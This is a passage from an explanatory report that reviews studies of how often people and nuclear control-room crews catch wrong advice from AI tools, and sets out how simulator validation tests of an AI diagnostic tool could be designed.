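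When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers concluded that the two were equally persuasive. In the last conversation the assistant could argue for either answer, so these figures measure how often people followed it, not how many errors they missed. The questions were also hard to judge without help. A separate group of students answered only 47% correctly, which is no better than guessing.

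The type of feedback probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Jones and colleagues showed people whether each answer was right. Vinas and colleagues showed whether one patient had recovered, which is very weak evidence about a label unless the doctor keeps count over many patients. Control-room crews could get either kind of feedback. A chemistry sample that confirms a tube leak shows whether the tool's diagnosis was correct, but a plant that keeps running normally after the crew follows the tool's advice may do so for many other reasons.

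### The same mistake from a colleague

Jones and colleagues also compared AI assistants with human ones, and people followed the AI more often (83% versus 65%). The AI's arguments may simply have been better. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) removed that possibility by showing experts identical mistakes and changing only who had supposedly made them.

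Researchers showed more than 1,300 teachers in Greece a piece of student work with a wrong mark, which the teachers could revise. The researchers randomly labelled the mark as coming from an AI or from a person. Silicon Canals reports that the suggested mark was always 5. In one version the student had four of five answers right and deserved an 8, and in the other the student had one right and deserved a 2. The researchers then measured how far each teacher's revised mark was from the fair one.

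When the suggested mark was too harsh, that distance was 22% larger if the teachers believed an AI had given it, according to PsyPost. When the mark was too generous, the AI label made no difference. The harsh AI mark had an effect even though the teachers could easily find the error by counting correct answers.

Because the labels were random, this is good evidence that experts can treat an AI's mistake more leniently than a colleague's. It doesn't show how often they miss an AI's mistakes, because the 22% larger gap could come from a few more teachers leaving the mark at 5 or from many teachers correcting it by slightly less. It also doesn't explain why the label mattered only for harsh marks.

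### Do experts do better?

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, give the best reason to think these results exaggerate the problem. Of the studies they collected, nine found automation bias and four did not. All four that did not had tested subject experts on a task from their own work.

Most of the studies that found the bias used either crowd workers, who earn money by finishing many small online tasks quickly, or experts doing something outside their job. Three tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias than the others. Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that many participants in the other studies had no reason to review the AI's recommendations properly.

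This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a handful of studies. Counting the studies that found a bias also treats a small study that failed to detect one as if it had shown there was none. Ziadeh and Knoche note that most studies that found automation bias asked people to predict future events, which is harder than judging the present. Expertise, motivation and difficulty varied together, so we can't tell from the survey which of them mattered.

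Several of the newer results fit the survey's conclusion. The readers in the lung trial did well. Beginner programmers fixed 16.7% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57.1%, although these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so the benefit came from knowing how to program. The physicians in the heart-sound study did poorly, but nearly half of them reported no professional experience.

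Other results suggest that expertise reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it. The dermatologists, answering questions in their own field, still gave up about a third of their right answers when the model contradicted them. In an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced ones from 82.3% to 45.5%.

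*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), a radiography study, reports a smaller effect. Wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points among all participants and by 9.6 points among students. It is hard to say why the radiologists' accuracy fell so much more. They had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, but the images and the form of the advice were also different.

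Control-room operators are well trained and doing their own job, so they probably catch wrong output more often than crowd workers and students do. But an operator may have dealt with a ruptured steam generator tube only in training. During such a rare event, the crew's expertise may be closer to that of the inexperienced radiologists than its years of service suggest.

### Why the rates can't be pooled

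Even among the studies that produced a percentage for wrong output, each measured something different.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schlicker and colleagues | Correct classifications | All sounds in the last block, where the AI was always wrong | 58.3% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Right answers that physicians kept | Wrong model answers shown to physicians who had started right | 64.6% |
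| Dissanayake and colleagues | Defects that participants fixed | Silent defects | 39% |
| Shi and colleagues | Correct majority or most common answers among three raters | Items that Sonnet got wrong, with its list of candidates as help | 20.6% |
| *Stuck on Suggestions* | Switches from right to wrong after wrong advice | All aided estimates | 7% |
| *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* | Cases of harm from adopting the AI's error | All aided readings | 0.2% |

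Converting all the figures to a share of wrong outputs would make them easier to compare, but they would still reflect differences in what people could have done alone. Shi and colleagues' raters got only 36.7% of Sonnet's wrong items right without help, so they were unlikely to have a high catch rate when using it. The dermatologists' 64.6% excludes every case in which the physician's initial answer was wrong. Including those cases lowers the figure to 34%.

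The difficulty of the errors matters at least as much. The same group of programmers fixed 8% of the defects in one task and 75% in another. If the researchers had used only the easier task, they could have reported that people catch most silent defects. Someone testing a control-room crew can likewise raise or lower the catch rate by choosing easier or harder errors.

The tools also differed in how often they failed. The AI was wrong on half of the heart sounds, about 12% of the dermatologists' decisions and 2% of the lung readings. People tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, yet the lung trial had the rarest errors and some of the best results. The readers' skill or the ease of checking a slide may have outweighed the effect of rarity, but the trial wasn't designed to separate these factors.

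What people learn before and during a task also changes how they check. The heart-sound physicians were first told the tool was 96% accurate, and only 37.5% reported a decline even when asked. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), 93% of participants who had been warned reported noticing errors, compared with 81.6% of those who had not. The two studies asked different questions about different tasks, and people who notice some errors may not reject every one. But the effect of the warning and the programmers' improvement after seeing their results are both reasons not to combine studies that gave people different expectations.

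Finally, the participants had different reasons to check carefully. The heart-sound physicians were volunteers, and no patient depended on their answers. At least one programmer admitted putting in less effort because the tasks felt unimportant. Either group might check more carefully at work. A licensed operator in a simulator, however, may check more carefully than on an ordinary night shift because someone is watching.

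## Whether a crew catches more than one person

Most of those participants worked alone, but a control room has several people on shift, and one may notice an error that another misses. Suppose an operator misses 40% of a tool's wrong outputs. If a second operator is equally good and checks independently, both will miss the same error 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time. People seldom check independently, though, so a second person usually helps less than this calculation suggests.

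### What the calculation leaves out

The 16% is right only if the second operator still has a 40% chance of missing an error that the first has already missed. In general,

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

Errors that one operator misses tend to be hard to spot, so a second operator usually misses more than 40% of them. Suppose that half of the tool's errors are obvious and each operator misses 10% of them, while the other half are subtle and each operator misses 70%. Each operator then misses 40% overall, but both miss 1% of the obvious errors and 49% of the subtle ones, or 25% of the total, even if they never influence each other. That figure rises if both read the same wrong advice before they look at the instruments, or if the second hears the first agree with the advice. If the second operator always goes along with the first, the pair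 misses 40%, the same as one operator alone.

People may also check less when they know someone else is checking. If each operator's catch rate fell from 60% to 45%, two independent operators would miss 30% of errors. The rate would have to fall to about 37% before the pair did no better than one person alone.

Finally, the calculation assumes that one objection is enough to stop the crew from following the tool. If the crew rejects an output only when both operators object, it catches only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the errors, compared with 60% for a single operator. However, letting either operator reject an output increases false rejections. If each operator wrongly objects to 5% of correct outputs, the crew will wrongly reject almost 10% of them. This does less harm if an objection only leads the crew to take another reading.

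### Pairs in the laboratory

Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt published a direct comparison of pairs and individuals in 2000. Of the 144 students they recruited, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. All of them used the same flight simulation and fallible aid as in Skitka's earlier experiment. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the gauges and the map, and worked through multiplication problems that stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

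The second person made no significant difference to either kind of error. Skitka reports that participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong directives, or 54%. If two people were each fooled 54% of the time and checked independently, both would be fooled by only 29% of wrong directives, or fewer than two of the six. With 48 pairs and 48 individuals, the experiment would very probably have detected an improvement that large, though it could have missed a small one.

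A co-pilot who noticed a problem still had to tell the pilot in time to press the right button, and the students had no real training as a crew. Professional pilots might manage this better. Mosier and others tested airline-style crews in a companion study, published in 2001, and the crews still made omission and commission errors. But as Skitka points out, that study had no equivalent group of pilots flying alone, so it can't show how much the second pilot helped.

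Neither study measured how much each person checked. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey measured this in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), with 36 people who each ran a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. While doing two other tasks, participants monitored an automated system that made 144 diagnoses. To verify a diagnosis, they had to open two readings. Some participants worked alone. The experimenters told the others that a partner at the next workstation was monitoring the same system and that only their joint performance would count.

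People working alone fully checked 78% of the diagnoses, while those with a partner checked 59%. Psychologists call this drop in effort social loafing. The gap tended to widen over time, as people working alone checked slightly more and people with partners checked slightly less.

In the pairs, at least one partner checked 87% of the diagnoses, not significantly more than the 78% checked by people working alone. Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can cancel the whole benefit of a second person. But with so few participants, the result is also compatible with a useful benefit, since the pairs left 13% of the diagnoses unchecked and the individuals left 22%. If partners had checked independently and as often as people working alone, they would have left only about 5% unchecked. The automation never failed during the experiment, so these figures show how often people checked, not how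 many errors they caught.

Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) added failures for participants to find. In two experiments, participants who shared the monitoring and expected only a team evaluation each found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the two partners together did no better than one person. When participants expected individual feedback, they checked about as much as people working alone, and pairs found more failures than individuals did. Part of the problem is therefore that nobody can tell who checked what, and a plant can change that.

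The task may also have to be fairly easy for a pair to lose the whole benefit of a second person. If partners miss failures independently, a 25% drop in each person's catch rate cancels the gain only when a person working alone would catch about 89% or more of the failures. If a person working alone would catch 60%, the same drop still leaves the pair catching 70%.

Pairs did do better in a harder task. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, had people search images for rare targets, as radiologists do with mammograms. Each of the two experiments had about 20 people working alone and 40 working in pairs, with one member of each pair inspecting the images after the other. In the first experiment, the second inspector could not see what the first had marked. The pairs showed no sign of loafing and found more targets than individuals,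 but also raised more false alarms. In the other experiment, the second inspectors could see the marks and spent significantly less time searching, but the pairs still found more targets than individuals.

A decision-support tool is in some ways like a first inspector whose marks the whole crew can see. A second operator sees the same marks as the first, and both may search less because of them.

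Adding people doesn't necessarily make a crew safer. Cymek and colleagues describe a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan in which adding a person reduces individual reliability by about 15% through loafing. In this calculation, groups of two or three are still more reliable than one person, but larger groups eventually become less reliable than someone working alone.

### When everyone sees the same wrong advice

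*Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when an AI gives everyone in a group the same wrong answer. Seventeen people watched a virtual landscape from a simulated drone and had 2.5 seconds to decide whether each object was a target. An AI put a red marker on objects it classified as targets and a blue marker on the rest. The participants knew the AI could be wrong. They worked alone, and the researchers later combined their answers into simulated teams of two to eight.

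In the harder, low-light scenes, the average person was right 84.5% of the time and the majority of a team of eight was right 89.4% of the time. The teams' advantage disappeared on objects the AI was wrong about, where the average person was right 43.5% of the time and the majority of eight was right 42.6% of the time.

A majority vote is more accurate than individual judgement when each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and less accurate when each is more likely to be wrong. If three people each have a 43.5% chance of being right and decide independently, their majority will be right only 40% of the time, and adding voters lowers that further. Wrong advice can therefore make the majority usually wrong just by making most people slightly more likely to be wrong than right, even if they never discuss the advice.

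Some participants resisted the wrong markers well. In Baker and colleagues' study, the best individual was 82.6% accurate when the AI was wrong, but a simple vote gave that person no more weight than anyone else. Giving more weight to confident answers raised the team's accuracy to 54.4%, and weighting answers according to brain activity recorded before each response raised it to 68.3%.

Members of a control-room crew can talk to each other, and they don't normally vote. One person who notices a conflicting reading can point it out, and that may be enough to correct the whole crew. But colleagues can also talk that person out of a correct view. Members of the simulated teams couldn't influence each other in either way, so the 42.6% is weak evidence of how often a real crew would catch the error.

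### Permission to doubt the tool

In a real crew, training and authority affect whether someone who doubts the tool can stop the others from acting. In two well-known accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews operating Patriot, an air-defence missile system, shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. Patriot's software classifies the objects on its radar and can recommend an attack or, in its automatic mode, carry one out.

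The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when the software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. If the classification had been right, the crew using the software would have been in danger. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired at the Tornado.

A British board of inquiry found that the crew was fully trained, but the training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and not on identifying false alarms. Under Patriot doctrine, crews were expected to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The software had also classified the aircraft as a type of missile that the rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire at in self-defence. According to the board, if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft when its flight path changed.

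The crew had little evidence against the classification. The Tornado's identification signal, which should have marked it as friendly, had probably failed, and the battery's own communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The accident is therefore a doubtful example of automation bias, which requires contrary evidence, but a good example of shared error, because another operator with the same screen and training would probably have agreed with the first.

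The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar conclusion about training in its 2005 review of Patriot's performance. It described Patriot as a largely automatic system whose operators had learned to trust the software. Such training makes sense for a heavy missile attack, when hesitation could be fatal, but in 2003 there were many friendly aircraft in the sky. We can't determine from an accident investigation how often differently trained crews would have held fire. Still, someone testing a crew should find out whether its members have the authority to delay an action the tool recommends, and whether they have ever practised doing so.

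### What licensed crews do

Licensed control-room crews have trained together more than the laboratory pairs, and some have explicit rules about checking. The closest evidence on how they handle wrong output comes from computerised procedures, software that compares plant readings with each step's requirements and shows a green tick if the plant meets them or a red cross if it doesn't.

*Experiments performed in Halden simulators, the link between technology and crew roles* (Bye, 2020) summarises tests in which the software showed the wrong symbol. Non-licensed operators at a training centre noticed the wrong crosses but missed the wrong ticks. A likely reason is that a cross interrupts the procedure and makes people look for a problem, whereas a tick lets them carry on.

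In a follow-up study at a nuclear plant's training simulator, the crew checked everything, and the problem of wrong ticks did not recur. Bye connects this with the plant's rules on how crews work, known as its conduct of operations, which called for this style of checking and which the crew had practised. This is the best sign so far that a working crew can avoid the laboratory pattern. But Bye describes only one crew, doesn't say how many wrong ticks it faced, and asks how it would cope with a heavier workload. Comparing a reading with a written limit is also easier than finding the flaw in a diagnosis.

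*Operator Response to Failure of a Computerized Procedure System* (Taylor, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2016 Halden pilot study that explored how operators responded when the software evaluated steps wrongly, lost track of the crew's place, or failed completely. The study was also meant to identify topics for later studies.

Another Halden experiment led to an argument about whether laboratory findings apply to licensed crews. A review of 18 mostly laboratory studies had found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but made people perform worse when the automation failed. This is called the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2019) looked for the effect in a full-scope nuclear simulator. Eight licensed crews tested a plant's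 pressure relief system by hand or with computerised procedures that automated varying amounts of the work.

During each run, a valve failed to close. Crews with more automation were not significantly worse at dealing with it, and they scored higher on situation awareness, their understanding of what was happening in the plant. The extra automation also did not have the expected effect on workload.

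Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), replied that the study had tested the wrong kind of failure. The valve was broken, but the procedure software was working and might well help a crew deal with the valve. They also doubted that eight crews were enough to detect a difference. The study measured awareness by asking operators which readings were important, not what those readings currently were. The operators' own ratings suggested that more automation made it harder to stay involved in the task.

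Jamieson and Skraaning defended their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and continued to warn designers that evidence for the effect in complex workplaces was lacking. They are right that experiments with students don't establish what licensed crews will do. But the first objection is decisive for testing whether crews catch wrong advice, because the software in their study never gave any. The crews also met a stuck valve in all four runs, so after the first run they probably expected another fault.

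### An independent adviser

If shared information and mutual reliance are the problem, one solution is to keep someone slightly apart from the crew. American nuclear plants already have a shift technical advisor, an engineer or scientist who helps the crew understand abnormal events. The NRC required plants to have one on duty by January 1980. An NRC white paper that argues for an "independent set of eyes" quotes guidance that the advisor should not operate the controls or command the crew.

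In a 2013 Halden study with Swedish operators, having an advisor helped in some circumstances but did not improve the crews' overall performance. Bye suggests that the advisors had become ordinary team members and taken on tasks from the shift supervisor. The advisors seemed to have a better overview when they watched the crew by video from another room.

Halden researchers later tested this by seating the advisor beside the supervisor, at a separate desk or in a separate room. The location made no difference to performance, but expert observers thought advisors did their independent job better from the separate room, and they saw groupthink more often when the advisor sat in the control room. Distance may help someone form a separate opinion, but the crew still has to ask for it and act on it. An advisor who reads the AI's diagnosis first loses some independence, even in another room.

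The quality of teamwork seems to matter more in complicated accidents. In another experiment that Bye describes, researchers rated how well crews consulted each other, shared leadership and backed each other up. Crews with higher ratings diagnosed a complex accident faster (a correlation of −0.60 between rating and time), but in a textbook accident the ratings barely correlated with time (0.01). A simple test scenario could therefore make a crew with poor teamwork look as good as any other.

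### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have given licensed control-room crews wrong advice from an AI tool and reported how often they caught it. The wrong ticks are the closest case, but conventional software produced them, and Bye does not report how often crews caught them.

One reason for the gap is that licensed crews are hard to get. One licensed crew took part in studies at the main Halden simulator in 2022 and seven did in 2023, according to *Halden Human Technology Organisation (HTO) Project*, a page from the NEA, the international agency that manages the project's finances. Halden has since planned experiments on failures in highly automated plants. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) describes them as small studies that test operators individually. Such studies may show which failures an operator misses, but not whether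 a colleague would have noticed them.

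## Choosing the conditions to test

Published experiments can't be used to determine how often a plant's own crews would catch wrong advice from a particular AI tool, so somebody has to test those crews. Integrated system validation, the nuclear industry's simulator test, already provides most of the procedure. The testers normally choose what goes wrong with the plant. For an AI tool, they also have to choose when its advice will be wrong and what the crew is likely to believe at that moment.

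### The nuclear procedure

The main guide is NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711, 2012), which NRC staff use to review new control rooms and changes to existing ones. Validation comes late, after the designers have checked that operators have every display and control they need and that each one follows design guidelines. A control room can pass those checks even though crews struggle to use all of it together.

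O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues (1997) set out much of the reasoning behind the procedure in *Integrated System Validation*. They argue that nobody can prove a control-room design valid, because no test can cover every situation that will arise in the plant. Testers can only try to show that a design fails, so passing an easy test is very little evidence that it works. They may accept a design that will perform badly in the plant or reject one that would have performed well, and easy scenarios make the first mistake more likely.

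The simulator should reproduce the whole control room, including displays that no scenario requires, because operators may waste time on them. If the simulator has no condenser-gas monitor, for example, the crew can't use one to discover that the AI tool is wrong about a leaking tube. Information should also arrive with the same delays as in the plant, because a chemistry sample that comes back immediately would make the error too easy to catch.

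NRC says participants should be licensed operators, not instructors or engineers, and should vary in experience and age as the plant's staff do. It wants testers to try the smallest permitted shift as well as the normal one. It also wants them to exclude anyone who helped design the system or took part in earlier evaluations, and not to choose crews because they are good. O'Hara and colleagues add that volunteers may be unrepresentative, and cite a warning that highly experienced and motivated operators do well with almost any reasonable system. A company with a new AI tool might start with the operators who are keenest on it, who may trust it more than their colleagues do.

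### Sampling the events

A plant can fail in far more ways than anyone could simulate, so testers need to choose a sample. Under NRC's guide, they should vary the condition of the plant, from routine start-up to instrument failures and serious accidents. They should also vary the tasks, which must include watching automatic systems that matter for safety and solving problems that the written procedures don't fully cover. Some tests should include circumstances in which people tend to do worse, such as heavy workload, fatigue, or a sudden rush of alarms after a quiet period. The guide also calls for situations designed to cause human errors, to test whether the crew recovers.

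One of the guide's examples of a hard problem is a ruptured steam generator tube with failed radiation monitors, much like the scenario in the simulator studies of human reliability analysis. The crew may be able to treat the symptoms by following procedures, but they need to understand the plant to identify the cause. A diagnostic tool could be very useful in such an event, but a wrong diagnosis would be particularly hard to catch.

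Testers can bias the sample without meaning to. The guide warns them not to rely too heavily on scenarios that everyone expects to end well, that are easy to run, or that are textbook accidents. The developer of an AI tool also knows which events the tool handles well, often because they resemble its training data, and may be tempted to favor them. The tool would seldom fail in a test made up of those events.

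Each scenario needs a written definition precise enough for testers to repeat the scenario with another crew. In the leak example, the definition would specify the wording of the shift log, how fast the leak reading rises, when the tool's diagnosis appears on the screen and when the run ends.

People playing staff outside the control room need scripts too. If the crew orders a chemistry sample, the person playing the technician should report the result after a realistic delay. But if that person suggests taking a sample, the test no longer shows whether the crew would have thought of it.

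### Crews expect faults in a simulator

O'Hara and colleagues explain that simulator sessions tend to be short because operators' time is expensive, so faults come much more often than in a real plant and participants look out for them. They describe an alarm study by Reiersen, Baker and Marshall that tried to avoid this with scenarios lasting about four hours. Participants brought a turbine from hot shutdown up to 92% power, and nothing went wrong until after the second hour. O'Hara and colleagues also recommend including some runs in which nothing fails.

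Expectation is an even bigger problem when the fault is in the tool's advice, because people miss more errors when errors are rare. Suppose a tool gives one wrong diagnosis in 1,000 during normal use, but testers make it wrong in one run out of four. Crews then meet errors 250 times as often as they would at work, and may soon start checking everything. Adding runs with correct advice helps, but no practical number of them can reproduce a year in which the tool was always right. The catch rate is therefore likely to be higher in a simulator than in the plant.

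Testers have only one chance to see how a crew responds to its first wrong output, so they should place that output after a long stretch of correct advice and record it separately from later ones. They can still follow NRC's rule that scenarios should come in a different order for different crews. To do both, they can give every crew the same number of correct outputs before the first error and change which plant event the error occurs in.

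According to the guide, participants should practise on scenarios that are not in the test until their performance stops changing. But operators may learn which buttons to press within days, while the habit of not checking the tool's advice could take months to form. If possible, testers should use crews that have already worked with the tool for some time in their ordinary simulator training.

A tester who knows that the diagnosis is wrong may also give this away by watching the crew more closely or pausing before answering a question. To prevent this, O'Hara and colleagues recommend double-blind testing where possible, so that neither the participants nor the people dealing with them know what to expect. Someone has to control the simulated leak, but the person playing the chemistry technician doesn't need to know what the tool has told the crew. Every crew should also hear the same briefing,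 without any warning about AI errors that operators would not get at work.

### Why ordinary validation isn't enough

Testers can include a faulty tool under the existing procedure. O'Hara and colleagues list decision aids among the equipment that scenarios should cover and include detecting failed automation among the difficult tasks that testers should consider. In its guide, the NRC asks for runs in which operators lose alarms, displays or computerised procedures.

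A crew can usually see that a display has gone blank, but a wrong diagnosis may look exactly like a right one. A crew could therefore handle every loss of equipment well and still follow wrong advice. It could also pass a series of ordinary accident scenarios by accepting the tool's correct diagnosis each time without checking it.

In *Guidelines for the Verification and Validation of Expert System Software*, Mirsky, Hayes and Miller (1995) studied expert systems, an earlier form of AI that applied rules written by human experts. One such system helped operators of boiling water reactors choose emergency procedures, and a plant in Taiwan had installed a version of it. Mirsky and colleagues wanted test scenarios that were realistic and challenging but within the system's intended range of use. They left recovery from software faults to separate tests of the code. This was a sensible way to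 test the system, but it couldn't show whether operators would notice when the system failed.

### Advice from good to badly misleading

A test with one wrong output may reveal little about how crews handle milder or more serious errors. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes an experiment that covered a wide range of errors. In it, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses reviewed 10 past intensive care cases and rated how concerned they were about each patient. Good performance meant high concern for patients heading for an emergency and low concern for the others.

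The participants saw some cases without AI help and others with an AI's estimate of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention, AI notes highlighting relevant data, or both. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) adds that every case came with a display of the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. The participants could therefore compare the prediction with other evidence, as a control-room crew can.

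When the AI's predictions were most accurate, participants performed 53% to 67% better than they did without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they performed 96% to 120% worse. These percentages are not catch rates, and the article doesn't explain how the researchers calculated them. The researchers may have measured the gap between participants' concern for emergency patients and their concern for the others. On that measure, a fall of 100% would mean that participants could no longer tell the two groups apart, and a larger fall would mean that they worried more about the non-emergency patients.

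The AI did badly on some cases that participants found easy without it, and its misleading predictions led them to misjudge cases they would otherwise have got right. The researchers could see this because they knew how people judged the same cases without help. Anyone who had only tested the nurses and the AI separately might have concluded that they would make a good team, since they did well on different cases.

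Adding the AI's explanatory notes to its prediction made no significant difference, and Ohio State University reports that performance collapsed even when the highlighted data didn't support the prediction. Notes shown without the prediction had a similar but weaker effect. A plant therefore shouldn't assume that its crews will catch a tool's errors just because the tool displays its evidence.

Morey and colleagues say their further analyses suggest that participants failed to recognise when the AI was wrong, rather than making too little effort or consciously deferring to it. However, most participants were undergraduates, and they worked from records without being able to examine the patient or ask for another test. An experienced crew that could order a sample might therefore do much better.

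The researchers draw three rules from their experiments. First, testers should study people and AI together. Second, they should include cases in which the AI does well, struggles and fails, and report the results for each separately. Third, developers shouldn't rely on patching the errors that a test reveals, because other errors will remain and a patch can create new ones. The test should therefore concentrate on whether people can recognise and recover from errors that nobody predicted.

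Morey and colleagues concede that such tests are slow and expensive compared with automated tests of an algorithm. But their results are a good argument for the expense, because testing the nurses or the AI alone would have missed the worst outcome. Their point about patches also means that if a plant's crew misses an error and the developer fixes it, repeating the same scenario shows only that the developer fixed that error.

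### A test plan for the leak

The core of a test plan is the four combinations of right and wrong judgements by the tool and the crew. The results are easier to interpret when compared with those of a crew that normally uses the tool but has to work while it is out of service, and those of a crew that has never used it.

The true cause is always a cracked tube. The tester uses the shift handover to influence the crew's first impression. In the neutral version, the monitor's recalibration is a routine log entry. In the misleading version, the outgoing supervisor says that the monitor has been reading high since the technicians worked on it.

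| Condition | Handover | Tool's diagnosis | What the run can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool right, crew right | Neutral | Tube leak | Whether the crew rejects good advice or loses time over it |
| Tool wrong, crew right | Neutral | Recalibration | Whether the crew catches the tool's error |
| Tool right, crew wrong | Misleading | Tube leak | Whether the crew accepts the correction |
| Tool wrong, crew wrong | Misleading | Recalibration | Whether the crew looks for other evidence when the tool agrees with it |
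| Tool unavailable | Neutral for some crews, misleading for others | None, and the crew can see that the tool is off | Whether a crew used to the tool can still find the leak |
| Crew without the tool | Neutral for some crews, misleading for others | None | How often crews find the leak if the plant never installs the tool |

Some crews will suspect the recalibration even after a neutral handover, and others will ignore the supervisor's remark. The crews without the tool show how often this happens. Suppose that after a neutral handover, nine out of ten crews without the tool find the leak, but only six out of ten do when the tool gives them the wrong diagnosis. The tool's error would then seem to have made three crews miss the leak. If only seven of the crews without the tool had found it, the error would seem to have misled just one.

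If crews that normally use the tool do worse when it is out of service than crews that have never used it, they may have become dependent on it. The best time to test crews that have never used the tool is before the plant installs it, because there may be none left later.

The NRC has sponsored a comparison of this kind for computerised procedures. Eight teams of two operators learned to run a scaled-down reactor facility with both paper and computerised procedures. Each team then handled one accident with paper and another with the computer. This design needs fewer people because each team is compared with itself. But all the teams had trained with the computer, so the study couldn't show how people who had never used it would perform.

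The table treats advice as either right or wrong, which is too simple for many real tools. A tester could add an output that correctly names a tube leak but puts it at 4 gallons a day instead of 8. The industry's guidelines call for only normal monitoring below 5 gallons a day, so this seemingly small error might keep the crew from increasing its attention when it should.

The next step is to vary severity, workload and time. The leak could stay small or climb towards the level at which the plant must shut down. The shift could be quiet, or the crew could also be dealing with a failed pump. The crew could have several hours to decide or only a few minutes. Even with two levels of each, the plan grows to

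6 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 combinations.

One crew would need 192 hours in the simulator to complete all 48 four-hour runs, and the crew would recognise the leak long before the end.

The tester can reasonably start by running all six conditions with a small leak on a quiet shift. If crews miss the tool's error even then, the tester has little reason to try harder versions until somebody improves the tool or the training. If they catch it, the tester can repeat the two conditions in which tool and crew disagree, first with a heavier workload and then with less time. Changing one thing at a time makes it easier to tell why a crew that succeeded on the quiet shift failed later.

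Some unlikely combinations of conditions are worth testing because an error could have serious consequences. Misdiagnosing a small leak may delay a shutdown by a day, but misdiagnosing a ruptured tube could let radioactive steam escape before anyone corrects the error. A sample based only on how often events occur would contain almost no ruptures.

To avoid showing a crew the same leak twice, the tester can write other events of similar difficulty and rotate the conditions among them. O'Hara and colleagues suggest using a Latin square to match crews with scenarios. For three crews, three events and three of the conditions, it might look like this:

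| Crew | Leaking tube | Failing pump seal | Stuck valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Tool wrong | Tool right | Tool unavailable |
| B | Tool right | Tool unavailable | Tool wrong |
| C | Tool unavailable | Tool wrong | Tool right |

Every crew meets each event once and works under each condition once. If crew A always got the wrong advice, a low catch rate might only mean that crew A was weak. O'Hara and colleagues advise against assigning scenarios at random, because chance evens out the differences between crews only when there are many crews. Even with this pattern, three crews are very few, since only one crew meets each pairing of event and condition. A real test would repeat the pattern with more crews and vary the order of the events.

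### Testing in stages

Licensed crews are too scarce to use on questions that a simpler test could answer. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Multi-Stage Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2019) proposes validating a control room throughout its development, from the first concept through individual subsystems to the complete design, and then during its use in the plant. Designers can then find problems while they are cheap to fix, and testers can cover more scenarios and improve their methods along the way.

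Several projects have generally started with simple tests and run fuller ones later. In Canada, engineers changing a reactor's shutdown system first walked through the changes with operators at a static mock-up, and later ran trials in the full training simulator. South Korean engineers tested a computerised control room repeatedly over more than a decade, starting with small trials of the basic concept.

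For an AI tool, testers could start by showing individual operators many right and wrong diagnoses at a desk, then save the full simulator for the kinds of error they tend to miss. Because a desk exercise has no competing alarms and no colleagues, a catch rate of 70% there is not an estimate of a crew's catch rate. Experts who reviewed the Nuclear Energy Agency report doubted that testers could meaningfully add up raw data from different stages. The final version relies on combining the conclusions of each stage instead.

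The agency also says that any change made after one stage of testing should be tested in a later stage, unless evidence shows that the change doesn't affect performance or that the earlier tests already cover it. This could be demanding for AI, because a developer may replace the underlying language model several times a year, and each new version may make different mistakes. Even if the new version is more accurate, its remaining errors could be more convincing, so the old catch rate may no longer apply.

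Testing in stages has its own drawbacks. The NRC advises against reusing participants from earlier evaluations, so each stage leaves fewer operators available for the final one. The Nuclear Energy Agency acknowledges that experience with the approach is limited and that keeping design separate from validation will be difficult. If developers see the scenarios and adjust the tool after each stage, the tool may do well on those scenarios but few others.

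### What control-room trials have covered

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, has developed a computerized operator support system, one of the best-known prototypes for helping nuclear crews diagnose faults. *Computerized operator support system and human performance in the control room* (Vilim, Grelle and colleagues, 2017) describes a version that helps operators detect faults earlier than they could with conventional equipment. Two licensed crews tried it in a full-scale simulator.

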